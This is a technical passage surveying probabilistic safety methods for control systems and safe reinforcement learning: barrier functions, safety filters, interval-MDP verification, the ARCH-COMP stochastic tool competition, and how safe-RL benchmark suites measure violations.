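For complicated dynamics, a designer can train a neural network as the barrier function. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train a network V together with a policy that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. V must be at most 1 at the start, be at least R in the unsafe region, and fall on average at each step until the system reaches the target. Dividing V by R gives a barrier function with γ = 1/R and c = 0, so the failure probability is at most 1/R over any horizon.

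They also prove a tighter bound for systems that can move only a limited distance per step. In such systems V cannot jump from 1 to R, so any failure takes at least N steps, for some N. If V shrinks on average by a factor q at each step, the bound improves to qᴺ/R. In their example, with R = 100 and q = 0.99, the bound falls from 1% to 0.13%.

These bounds require the conditions to hold at every relevant state. A network that meets them at a million sampled states may still violate them between samples, and a single violation invalidates the proof. A verifier can check a grid of states instead, given bounds on how fast V and the dynamics can change between grid points, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. Laurenti and Lahijanian identify this exponential growth as a main obstacle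 for neural barriers.

Certification can be difficult even with two variables. Žikelić and colleagues trained a policy to cross a square of nine rooms while random noise disturbed its movements. The policy sometimes hit a wall, and their procedure could not find a certificate for the whole task within its time limit. They then split the task into moves between neighbouring rooms, allowing up to four hours for each, and found a route of three certified moves. The chance of completing the route is at least the product of the three certified probabilities. The procedure also ran out of time on some other moves, which does not show that those moves were unsafe.

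### Probabilistic control barrier functions

A barrier function can also drive a safety filter while the robot is running. The 2025 paper by Mestres and colleagues requires that in every safe state x there be an action for which

P( h(next state) ≥ α h(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Of the actions that meet this condition, the filter applies the one closest to the policy's proposal. If the current state x is safe, h(x) ≥ 0, so the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, and the conversion from per-step risk to p applies.

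Checking the condition directly requires the full distribution of the disturbance, so the paper derives four stricter conditions that need less information, each named after the inequality or method behind it. They concern the margin D = h(next state) − αh(x), which must not be negative. The last column of the table applies them to a failure probability of at most ε = 0.05 over H = 1,000 steps, which requires δ to be about 0.00005.

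| Version | What the designer needs | Condition at each step | For ε = 0.05 and H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | Mean of D and an upper limit b on D | Mean of D at least (1 − δ)b | Mean within 0.005% of b |
| Cantelli | Mean and variance of D | Mean at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above 0 | About 140 standard deviations |
| Hoeffding | Disturbance samples and limits on their effect on D | Sample average of D at least (1 − δ)b plus an allowance for sampling error | Average within 0.005% of b, after the allowance |
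| Scenario | Disturbance samples, with D concave in the action | D at least 0 for every sample | About 425,000 samples in a one-dimensional problem, for 95% confidence |

If the designer knew that D was Gaussian, a mean of only 3.9 standard deviations above zero would be enough. Suppose gusts change the drone's height with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step and α is 0, so that D is the drone's next height above the limit. The drone would then have to fly at least 3.9 cm above the limit under the Gaussian model and at least 1.4 metres above it under the Cantelli version.

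The Cantelli margin is so large because it covers every distribution with the given mean and variance. One of these is almost constant but drops by 140 standard deviations about once in 19,500 steps. Real gusts are unlikely to behave like this, but the mean and variance alone are not enough to rule it out. The gap between the Cantelli and Gaussian margins is much smaller when the allowed risk is higher. At the per-step risk of 0.1 that the researchers used in simulation, Cantelli requires 3 standard deviations and a Gaussian model requires 1.3.

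That simulation is the corridor walk described earlier, in which far fewer runs failed than the bound allowed. The researchers also increased the random sideways pushes until each filter became infeasible, meaning that no action met its condition. In a corridor one metre wide, the Markov version became infeasible at a standard deviation of 0.03 metres, Hoeffding at 0.13, Cantelli at 0.16 and the scenario version at 0.21. Versions with fewer violations generally became infeasible at lower noise. An older filter that constrains only the expected value of h remained feasible until 0.25 but did not meet the prescribed safety level. The scenario filter took 80 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 4 for the others.

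The Hoeffding version's bound requires bounded disturbances, but the pushes in this simulation were Gaussian, and so unbounded. The bound therefore does not strictly apply, although this version's measured failure rate was low.

The researchers also tested the Hoeffding filter on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, walking along a slanted ramp covered with slippery plates. They first recorded 5,000 steps on the same course to measure the disturbances. Without a filter, or with one that ignored the disturbances, the robot consistently left the permitted strip. With the Hoeffding filter, it stayed inside in four of five runs. This is good evidence that accounting for the noise helped. But one failure in five runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure probability up to about 0.66, so the test provides little evidence about whether a particular bound holds.

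All these filters assume that the robot knows its state exactly. Lin and Egerstedt (2026) drop that assumption in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*. Their filter requires the predicted mean of h, minus a chosen number of standard deviations, to stay above a fraction of the current estimate of h. The standard deviation includes sensor noise, so a robot keeps further from obstacles in fog. Their bound on p assumes that the random errors have light tails, meaning large errors are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. In motion-planning tests, their method found more collision-free routes to the goal within the time allowed than an expectation-based filter and a Cantelli-type filter, both of which they adapted to noisy estimates.

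### Testing whether a safe backup plan exists

A car that is safe now may be going too fast to stop before the next bend. Predictive safety certification checks for this with *model predictive control*, in which a computer uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, applies the first one, then plans again.

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) first describes the test without noise. A learning policy proposes an action, and the filter searches for a plan that starts with this action, respects every limit and ends in a *terminal safe set*, where a simple known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, this set could be the states in which it is driving straight along the middle of the road. If such a plan exists, the filter applies the proposed action. Otherwise it applies the closest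 action that has a safe plan. At least one such action always exists, because the system can still follow the rest of the previous plan and then switch to the terminal controller.

Noise makes the real car drift away from any plan, so the filter plans for a noise-free *nominal* car while a feedback controller steers the real one back towards it. The designer computes a *tube*, a region around the nominal state that contains the real state with a chosen probability at each step. The nominal car must stay far enough inside the limits for the whole tube to fit. The filter continues each plan from the nominal state rather than the measured one, so it still has a plan after even a very large disturbance.

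The result is a separate chance constraint for each time step. In the paper's simulated car example, the constraint level is 98% and a learning episode has 60 steps. The car may thus be off the road with probability up to 0.02 at each step. Adding these risks gives p ≤ 1.2, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee p ≤ 0.05 this way, the designer would have to raise the level to 99.92%.

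How much a stricter guarantee widens the tube depends on the noise model. A designer who knows only the variance must compute the tube from Chebyshev's inequality, which, like Cantelli's, holds for every distribution with that variance. For the car's six state variables, the tube's half-width is then 17 standard deviations at the 98% level and 85 at 99.92%. With Gaussian noise, the half-widths are 3.9 and 4.8. A designer who can justify the Gaussian assumption can therefore get the stricter guarantee with a modestly wider tube, but one who cannot would probably need a tube too wide to be practical.

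Wabersich and colleagues built the model from 30 seconds of driving data and widened the tube to cover the model's errors. During the first 30 learning episodes, the unfiltered learner often left the road, while the filtered one never did. On average over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the filter slightly slowed learning and slightly worsened final performance.

### Long-term safety from a one-step check

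Planning further ahead takes more computation at every step. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, do most of that work in advance. Let F(x) be the probability that the system, starting from x, stays safe for the next T seconds. They estimate F before deployment, either from simulated trajectories or by an approximate backward calculation. While the system runs, the filter allows only actions for which

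expected rate of change of F ≥ −α (F − (1 − ε))

Here α is a positive constant. With α = 1 and ε = 0.1, F may fall by at most 0.05 per second when it is 0.95, must not fall when it is 0.9, and must rise when it is below 0.9. The filter needs only the present value of F and its slope, but F already accounts for long-term risk. The paper proves that if F starts above 1 − ε, its expected value stays at or above 1 − ε at all times.

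This filter was tested against three that account only for the immediate future. One simulation included a trap just before the unsafe region. In the trap, the state was still safe, but the controls no longer worked and the system drifted towards failure. When each filter took the riskiest action it allowed, the expected safety probability fell to zero for the other three filters and stayed near 0.8 for the new one, below the target of 0.9. This shortfall may be because the dynamics change abruptly at the edge of the trap, while the theorem assumes that F is smooth.

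The guarantee covers each period of T seconds separately, so with ε = 0.1, ten consecutive periods could together have a failure probability of 1. If the designer calculates F for the unfiltered policy, the theorem bounds the risk that would follow if that policy took over, not the failure probability p of the filtered system.

### What breaks the bounds

An error in the noise model affects the tightest bounds most. For example, a filter that keeps the mean of D 3.9 standard deviations above zero ensures that p is at most 0.05 over 1,000 Gaussian steps. If the real standard deviation is 20% larger, the margin is only 3.2 standard deviations and the bound rises to about 0.45. The same error raises the Cantelli bound only from 0.05 to 0.07. Some of the conservatism of moment-based bounds therefore protects against errors in the model.

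Most of these methods also assume that the disturbance at each step is independent of earlier ones, which is false when gusts persist from one step to the next. During a long gust, the average disturbance differs from the one in the model, so the true expected rise in B can exceed c for many steps in a row. The designer can restore the bound by including the wind speed in the state, but this enlarges the state space they must check.

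A filter's bound also fails if the robot reaches a state where no action meets the condition. Engineers often let the filter violate the condition slightly in such cases so that it always returns an action, but the per-step risk may then exceed δ. The designer can still get a valid bound by adding the probability of ever reaching such a state to the original bound. If this happens in 1% of episodes, a bound of 0.05 becomes 0.06.

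Actuator limits are a common reason for such states. The basic conditions of Cosner and colleagues and of Mestres and colleagues allow actions of any size, but a drone's rotors have a maximum thrust. A filter whose barrier function meets these conditions may therefore still be unable to stop a fast descent. Predictive certification accounts for actuator limits when it plans. The simulated car can request accelerations between −6 and 2 m/s², but its plans use only those between −5.4 and 1.3 m/s², which leaves the rest for the feedback controller.

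Even this reserve is only a chance constraint. With unbounded noise, the feedback controller will occasionally command more than the actuator can deliver. The car would then apply its maximum, and its deviation from the plan would no longer follow the equation used to size the tube. A barrier function can cover this case if the designer computes the function's expected rise using the actions the actuator can deliver.

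## Bounds from dynamic programming, and the tool competition

Dynamic programming avoids the barrier bound's single worst-case allowance, c, by calculating the failure probability state by state, backwards from the end of the episode. With a handful of states, the answer is exact. A real drone's height and speed vary continuously, so a computer has to work on a grid, and the tightness of the bound depends on how fine a grid the designer has the computing power to use.

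### Working backwards from the horizon

Let Vₜ(x) be the lowest achievable probability of failure by the horizon H for a drone that is in state x at step t. At the horizon nothing remains to be decided, so V_H(x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. At earlier steps an unsafe state again has the value 1, and a safe state has the value

Vₜ(x) = minimum over actions of E[ Vₜ₊₁(next state) ]

V₀(x) is then the lowest p that any policy can achieve from the start state x. To evaluate an existing policy, the designer replaces the minimum with the action the policy takes.

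Suppose the drone can be high, low or failed. When high, it stays high with probability 0.9 and sinks to low with probability 0.1. When low, it can hold its height, which keeps it low with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05. Or it can climb through rougher air, which takes it to high with probability 0.92 and fails with probability 0.08. A failed drone stays failed. Over two steps the recursion gives these failure probabilities:

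| Steps left | High | Low, if it holds now | Low, if it climbs now | Better choice when low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Hold |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 | 0.08 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.08 | Climb |

Holding is safer with one step left, but with two left the climb is worth its extra risk because the drone spends the last step where it cannot fail. The best policy therefore depends on the time remaining as well as the state. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove, under continuity conditions on the dynamics, that also remembering earlier states or choosing actions at random cannot lower p further.

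They also show that barrier bounds approximate the same recursion. A barrier function B replaces V_H with something at least as large, and the constant c replaces the separate calculation at each state.

### From a grid to an interval

To apply the recursion to continuous states, the designer divides the safe set into cells. One option is to treat every state in a cell as if it behaved like a single representative point. This gives an approximation, which provides a bound only with a proven limit on the error. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes formal abstraction, which has a proven relation to the original system, from ordinary numerical gridding, which often has none.

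An *interval Markov decision process* builds the error into the model by recording, for each cell, action and destination, the lowest and highest transition probability over all points in the starting cell. A computer then runs the recursion twice, once with the least favourable probabilities the intervals allow and once with the most favourable.

For example, suppose that from one cell the drone moves to cell A with probability 0.80 to 0.90, to cell B with probability 0.08 to 0.18, and out of the safe set with probability 0 to 0.04. The failure probabilities from A and B are 0.01 and 0.10. The least favourable case starts from the three lower limits, which leave 0.12 to distribute. It assigns as much as possible to failure, which is 0.04, and the other 0.08 to B. The result is

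0.80 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.064

The most favourable case assigns as much probability as possible to A first, which gives 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.019. The true failure probability from every point in the cell lies between 0.019 and 0.064. The upper bound can be loose because there may be no single point with the least favourable value of all three probabilities. Smaller cells narrow the intervals.

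Laurenti and Lahijanian tried the interval method on the random walk from the previous section, for which a polynomial barrier gave p ≤ 0.1725 and the true value is below 0.02. The method gave p ≤ 0.244 with 20 cells, which is worse than the barrier, and p ≤ 0.025 with 100 cells. They prove that on a bounded box the bound and the policy both converge to the best possible ones as a uniform grid becomes finer. The interval between the bounds accounts only for gridding error, not for errors in the noise model.

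### Why the grid becomes too large

Making the cells five times narrower took five times as many cells on that line. With seven state variables, it would take 5⁷, or 78,125, times as many. The same exponential growth limits the checking of neural barriers. Lavaei and colleagues point out that the number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, since the designer usually has to grid them too.

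The table of transitions grows faster still, because it has an entry for every combination of starting cell, action and destination. A patrol robot that moves on a plane has only two state variables, but in the 2025 edition of a tool competition described below, one program modeled it with 1,681 cells and 441 actions, which makes about 1.2 billion combinations. The transition tables took 8.84 gigabytes of memory, according to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

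### Intervals from sampled transitions

So far the intervals have come from known equations. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that estimates them from a simulator that can start in any state. The user must also supply a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states under the same action and disturbance.

The tool samples many transitions from each cell under each action. It draws a ball around each sampled successor, large enough to contain the successor of every other point in the cell under the same disturbance. Suppose that of 1,000 balls, 600 lie entirely inside a destination cell and 750 at least touch it. The same 1,000 disturbances would then send the system from any point in the starting cell to the destination between 600 and 750 times. The tool widens this range to allow for sampling error and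 uses the result as the interval.

All the intervals must be right at once, so the tool divides the permitted error β equally among them. With a million intervals and 95% confidence, each may be wrong with probability 0.00000005. A cell that none of 10,000 samples reached then still has an upper limit of about 0.0017. These small probabilities add up over thousands of cells, and the worst-case calculation assigns them to the most dangerous cells. DARSY therefore uses a small first batch of samples to find where successors tend to land, computes intervals only for those cells from a second batch, and counts landing anywhere else as a failure. It can also add limits on the probability of reaching whole blocks of cells, which can only tighten the bound.

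The output is a certificate with a confidence level, and it depends on the Lipschitz constant being large enough. In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) also estimate that constant from data. They prove that, with n samples and d state variables, the errors in the constant and the transition probabilities eventually shrink in proportion to n^(−1/(3 + d)). At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 1,024 times as much with seven.

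### Model checking a trained policy

A policy trained by reinforcement learning is harder to analyze because there is no simple description of which action its neural network takes in each state. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with an algorithm named MOSAIC. It relies on probabilistic model checking, in which a program exhaustively computes the probability of an event in a finite model. The user supplies the network, exact equations for the environment and the probabilities of actuator faults. After the start, these faults are the only source of randomness.

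MOSAIC begins with boxes of start states. It bounds the network's output over each box and, if the network might choose different actions within it, splits the box until each piece has one action or reaches a minimum size. For each piece and each possible fault, it then computes a new box that contains every state the piece could reach, and it repeats the process up to the horizon. Where a box contains pieces with different actions, the model checker uses the piece that leads to the highest failure probability. This gives an upper bound on p for each box of start states. Splitting the boxes with high bounds and rerunning the analysis can show that parts of them are safe.

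Bacci and Parker trained policies to balance a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with a 20% chance at each step that the action would execute twice. They bounded the probability of failure over seven steps. For the pendulum, this took roughly 50 minutes and up to 225,000 abstract states, though the system has only two variables. For some start states the upper bound was zero, which proves that the policy cannot fail from them within seven steps under that fault model. But training episodes ran for up to 1,000 steps, so the bounds cover only a small part of a full-length episode. MOSAIC gives no lower bound, so a high upper bound may result from either a dangerous start or a coarse box.

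A later tool, StochasticBarrier.jl, combines the two families of methods. It divides the state space into regions, computes interval transition probabilities between them and then finds a barrier function by convex optimization (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Its developers first built it for systems whose dynamics include neural networks.

### The stochastic-models competition

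ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" for programs that verify control systems. Developers join a group, agree on problems and run their own tools, under rules set out in ARCH's *Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. The group for stochastic models held no competition in 2024. It returned in 2025 with results from six tools:

| Tool | Method |
|---|---|
| IntervalMDP.jl | Interval Markov decision processes on a grid |
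| IMPaCT | The same, computed in parallel on processors or graphics cards |
| AMYTISS | Markov decision processes on a grid, for time-limited tasks |
| SySCoRe | A model with fewer variables, then a grid, with a bound on the error from both |
| PRoTECT | Polynomial barrier functions |
| hpnmg | Integration over the random switching times of a system, or guided simulation |

The benchmark systems include a patient under automated anaesthesia, a heated building, a patrol robot, a road vehicle, a sewage plant and the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system. The specifications also vary. A safety specification requires the system to stay within limits, so the probability of meeting it is 1 − p. A reachability specification requires the system to reach a target, and a reach-while-avoid specification requires it to do so without entering a forbidden region. A robot that stays safe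 but never reaches its target fails the last two specifications, so the probabilities of meeting them are not values of 1 − p.

The tools' coverage of the benchmarks is patchy. The *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* described tools for stochastic models as being at an early stage compared with non-probabilistic ones, and the competition's organizers were collecting minimal problems that every tool could run. The 2025 group again added simplified versions of existing benchmarks. It also introduced a benchmark in which a laboratory water tower must hold between 28 and 155 litres, with demand based on 88 days of measurements from a Danish supplier. It reported no tool results for this benchmark.

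The 2025 results are the latest for this group. The 2026 proceedings, EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), contain eight papers, none on stochastic models. Two stochastic tools joined other groups that year: PRoTECT joined the nonlinear dynamics group, and StochasticBarrier.jl joined a group for deterministic systems, where its probability intervals reduce to a yes or no for each transition.

### How tight the bounds were

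The results for IntervalMDP.jl show most clearly how tight the bounds are, because they include both lower and upper bounds for most tasks. The program finds the policy with the highest guaranteed probability of success, then computes an upper bound for that policy. The mean gap is the difference between the two bounds, averaged over the cells.

| Task | State variables | Cells | Guaranteed probability of success | Mean gap |
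|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot: reach a target | 2 | 441 | 99.99% on average | 0.007% |
| Patrol robot: reach it and avoid an obstacle | 2 | 1,681 | 99.98% on average | 0.02% |
| Anaesthesia: stay within limits for 10 steps | 3 | 4,800 | 34.31% on average | 65.69% |
| Building: hold two temperatures for 6 steps | 4 | 1,225 | 6.20% on average | 24.67% |
| Building: hold one temperature for 6 steps | 7 | 4,915,200 | Below 10⁻¹⁰ everywhere | Over 99.99% |
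| Vehicle: reach a target | 7 | 157,500 | 0 | Not reported |

The number of variables explains only part of this spread. Like the patrol robot, the Van der Pol oscillator has two variables, yet its mean gap was 63.70% even with 2,500 cells. The patrol robot's task is unusually forgiving because the robot can move up to 10 units per step in a square 20 units wide and has unlimited time to try again after a miss. If each attempt has a guaranteed 50% chance of success and a miss does no lasting harm, ten attempts give 99.9%. In a safety task, the same looseness lowers the guaranteed probability at every step, and later steps cannot raise it again.

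For anaesthesia, the average lower bound and the mean gap add up to 100%, so the average upper bound was 100% to two decimal places. On average, the true probability of staying safe could be anywhere from about a third to 1. A small gap does not necessarily mean that the policy performs well. In the four-variable building, the bounds average 6% and 31%, which is strong evidence that the computed policy usually fails the task.

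The vehicle's bound, which took more than 30 hours to compute, was zero for a simpler reason. No cell fitted entirely inside the target, so the program could not count arrival in any cell as success. The result therefore gives no information about the vehicle. DARSY avoids this problem by adding grid lines along the edges of every target and forbidden region.

SySCoRe obtained a very different figure for the seven-variable building, with a guaranteed probability of success that peaked at 0.973. It first replaced the seven variables with two, which allowed a grid of nine million cells, and finished in 71 seconds. With two longer horizons, the peak fell to 0.962 and 0.954.

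The guarantee can still hold after the model is reduced, because SySCoRe bounds how far the reduced model can depart from the full one. For the four-variable building, also reduced to two variables, the temperatures in the two models agree to within 0.1 degrees, except with probability 0.0054 per step. Over five steps, this adds up to about 0.027, almost exactly the difference between 1 and the peak of 0.973 that SySCoRe reached there too. When the developers left out one refinement, this error doubled and the peak fell to 0.946. Most of the lost probability therefore appears to come from the reduction, not from the building's own disturbances.

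### Why the results are not a ranking

SySCoRe's guarantee for the seven-variable building is more than a billion times IntervalMDP.jl's, but the two figures may not be comparable. One of them is the guarantee from the best start state only, and the 2025 report by Abate and colleagues notes confusion between implementations about the correct equations, including whether the system has a control input at all. The tasks also differed for the four-variable building, where SySCoRe had to control one temperature and IntervalMDP.jl two.

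The three tools solved different problems under the name "anaesthesia". IntervalMDP.jl computed drug doses to keep the patient within limits. IMPaCT searched for a policy that brings the patient to a target region. PRoTECT tested whether the patient stays safe with no drug input, from a smaller set of start states. It reports a guaranteed probability of 0.95, but the constants printed beside that figure do not reproduce it. PRoTECT's table labels such probabilities "confidence", but they are lower bounds on 1 − p and are unrelated to the confidence 1 − β of a certificate based on data. IMPaCT's entries give running times and memory but no probabilities, so they give no evidence of tightness.

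Tools can give different results even for the same equations. On the patrol robot's reach-while-avoid task, with the same grid and no extra disturbance, AMYTISS gives 0.81 and IntervalMDP.jl gives an average of 0.9998. A likely reason is that the benchmark sets no time limit for the task, but AMYTISS works with bounded horizons. Running times are also hard to compare because the teams used different computers.

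The sewage plant comes closest to a direct comparison. Several tools estimated the probability of the same rare event for four sizes of storage buffer. Most did so in 2021, and hpnmg's new simulation method followed in 2025. For the largest buffer, their estimates range from 0.92 to 1.05 in a million, and the new method's confidence interval overlaps those of the other simulators in every case. However, ProbReach, which computes strict upper bounds, gives at most 0.915 in a million, while hpnmg's numerical integration gives 0.973 in a million with an estimated error of about a millionth of that value. These results cannot both be right for the same model, so either the two versions of the plant differ slightly or one tool's stated error is too small.

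## Benchmark suites and their safety measures

The tools in ARCH-COMP calculate probabilities from equations. Researchers who train policies usually run the policies and count violations instead, which requires shared tasks and shared rules for counting. Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, safe-control-gym and CRAX are suites of simulated tasks made for this purpose. They differ in what counts as a violation, and the usual ways of summarizing violations can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

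### The four suites

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) has three robots: a point that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged walker. Each must reach goals, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered arena, at two levels of difficulty, and running into the clutter adds to a cost. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the suite in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and propose constrained RL, usually formulated as a CMDP, as the field's standard. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, reckless driving may be profitable. Constrained RL instead lets the designer choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

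*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends this suite with more robots, more realistic camera images, tasks with a speed limit, and tasks in which several policies each control part of one body. It also adds a pair of robotic hands that must throw and catch a ball without bending certain finger joints too far.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved tasks of this kind onto graphics processors. Its peak simulation speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on the same hardware. Some of its eight tasks are adapted from Safety-Gymnasium. In one new task, a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, and in another, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground.

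Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare control methods and RL on the same tasks. The suite has two systems: a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that moves along a vertical line or in a vertical plane. A later version adds a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions.

| | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium | safe-control-gym | CRAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
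| Tasks | Reach goals, press buttons, push a box | The same, plus circling, crossing a map, running under a speed limit and handling a ball | Hold a position or follow a path | Eight tasks at three levels, including reaching goals, running under a speed limit and walking under a ceiling |
| Source of randomness | Layout of each episode | Layout, goal positions, start direction | Start state, physical parameters, noise and outside forces, as the user chooses | Positions of goals, targets and hazards |
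| Violation | Running into clutter | Entering a hazard, touching an obstacle, crossing a boundary, moving too fast or bending a joint too far | Any state or input beyond its limit | Touching a hazard, crossing a boundary, moving too fast, rising too high or putting down a restricted foot |
| Usual budget | Set by the user | 25 per episode | None: limits apply at every step | 25 per episode |
| Evaluation episodes | Averages from learning curves | 10 evaluation rounds over several seeds | No set number | 128 |
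| Model of the dynamics supplied | No | No | Yes | No |

In the three RL suites, randomness comes mainly from the layout rather than from disturbances at each step, such as gusts, so the failure probability p is largely a probability over start states.

### Whether control methods can take part

For the drone that moves along a vertical line, safe-control-gym supplies the equation

z̈ = T/m − g

where z̈ is the vertical acceleration, T the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The suite provides this as a formula that a program can differentiate, together with the limits on the state and the thrust. A predictive controller or a barrier filter can use it to calculate the effect of an action before applying it.

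The other suites provide only a simulator, which returns the next state after each action. A control method can still be tested on them if its designer fits a model to recorded data. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) does this for four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using 100,000 to 200,000 recorded steps for each model. Tomilin and colleagues tested no model-based methods on CRAX.

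The control methods are given a model, which provides information that the RL policies lack. In some tests, Yuan and colleagues gave the controllers models with greatly overestimated physical parameters, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

Users of safe-control-gym also choose the distribution of the disturbances, so they could calculate a bound on p with barrier functions or dynamic programming and compare it with the share of simulated episodes that fail. Yuan and colleagues do not report such a bound. The bound would apply only to the supplied equations, while the test runs use a separate physics engine whose behavior may differ slightly from them.

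### What a budget of 25 means

Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX both normally use a cost budget of 25 per episode, but the share of unsafe steps this allows depends on the episode's length. CRAX episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps. If each violating step adds 1 to the cost, the budget allows violations on 12.5% of steps in the shortest episodes and 1.25% in the longest.

Many CRAX costs vary with the severity or number of violations instead of being just 0 or 1. The humanoid's cost rises in proportion to its height above the limit. In another task, a two-legged walker's cost depends on the square of how far its foot is inside a hazard. The six-legged robot incurs a separate cost for each restricted foot that touches the ground, so a single step can count several times. A total cost of 20 could come from a few serious violations or from hundreds of slight ones.

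Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its mean episodic cost is below 25. On the easiest level of the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training, had a mean cost of 24.9 and counts as safe. FOCOPS, which limits how much each update can change the policy, had a mean cost of 25.1 and counts as unsafe. FOCOPS earned more reward (37.2 compared with 34.3), but the paper's summary lists PPO-Lagrangian as the winner. When mean costs are this close to the limit, small random differences can decide which algorithms count as safe.

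The budget can also be too loose to test an algorithm's safety. PPO, a standard RL algorithm that ignores the cost, had an average cost of 20.2 on the easiest level of the ceiling task and 15.0 on the walker's hazard course. Both averages are within the budget, so PPO counts as safe on both, and it earned the most reward of any algorithm on the ceiling task.

Tasks with the same name in different suites do not necessarily give comparable scores. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made their goal and pushing tasks harder than the originals. They also compared one closely matched task, in which a four-legged robot must stay below 2.62 m/s. PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of about 3,000 in both suites, with costs that oscillated around 25, but it took about 1.0 million steps to level off in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium.

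### Evaluation episodes and training seeds

The number of evaluation episodes limits how small a failure rate a test can detect. With 10 episodes, the smallest nonzero failure rate it can measure is 10%, and with 128 it is 0.8%. But the main results for Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX are mean costs, which show neither how many episodes failed nor the worst-10% costs that Tetteh and Fleming measured on Safety-Gymnasium.

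It is also unclear which episodes the CRAX figures describe. Tomilin and colleagues say in one place that they averaged 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, and in another that the reported costs come from training rollouts. The difference could matter because RL policies usually choose their actions at random during training, whereas Kushwaha and Biron remove this randomness when they evaluate a policy. The closed loops with and without this randomness are different systems and can have different values of p.

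More episodes reduce the uncertainty about one trained policy, but not the variation between training runs. Tomilin and colleagues measured this variation by training every algorithm with 20 random seeds on the easiest level of each task. On average, the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Adding seeds beyond five narrowed it much less. A narrow interval from a few seeds can be misleading. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores.

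### Five measures applied to ten episodes

Papers describe violations with five main kinds of measure:

- The *mean episodic cost* is the total cost of an episode, averaged over episodes. It estimates E[C].
- The *share of violating steps* is the number of steps in violation divided by the number of all steps.
- The *share of violating episodes* is k/n, the estimate of p.
- *Cumulative violations in training* are the violations, or their total cost, over all the episodes from which the policy learned.
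- The *size of a violation* is how far the state goes beyond its limit.

Suppose two drones must stay at least one metre above the ground, and each flies ten episodes of 200 steps. Drone A has no violations in nine episodes and spends 100 steps of the other at 0.98 metres. Drone B has no violations in two episodes and spends five steps at 0.5 metres in each of the other eight. The table gives the value of every measure for these flights, with the ten episodes counted as a complete training run for the training measures.

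| Measure | Drone A | Drone B | Safer drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost, at 1 per violating step | 10 | 4 | B |
| Mean episodic cost, at 1 per metre below the limit per step | 0.2 | 2 | A |
| Share of violating steps | 5% | 2% | B |
| Share of violating episodes | 10% | 80% | A |
| Largest violation | 2 cm | 50 cm | A |
| Violating steps in training | 100 | 40 | B |

Even the mean episodic cost can favor either drone, depending on how cost is defined. Drone B looks safer if every violating step has a cost of 1, but drone A looks safer if the cost depends on the depth of the violation. Two papers could therefore report the "mean cost" of the same flights and reach opposite conclusions.

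If each violating step costs 1 and all episodes have the same length, the mean cost and the share of violating steps always give the same ranking. When episodes end early, they can disagree, and the mean cost can rank a crash as safer than a full flight with slight violations. For example, a drone that hits the ground at step 20, with no earlier violation, has a cost of 1 and violates on 5% of its steps, while one that flies all 200 steps with four slight violations has a cost of 4 and violates on 2% of them.

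Several CRAX robots can benefit from falling, because a fall ends the episode. Only the walker's hazard course adds a cost for falling. In the speed-limit task, a fall adds no cost and leaves the robot fewer steps in which to exceed the limit.

A measure also depends on which limits it covers. Kushwaha and Biron trained quadrotor policies with a safety filter that used barrier functions for some of the drone's limits. When the drone had to follow a three-dimensional path, the filter enforced only the minimum altitude. Policies trained with this filter and SAC, a standard RL algorithm, never went below that altitude in 250 test episodes, but they broke at least one of the drone's limits on 12.6% of steps. The estimate of p is therefore zero for the altitude limit alone and, if the episodes were equally long, at least 0.126 for all the limits together.

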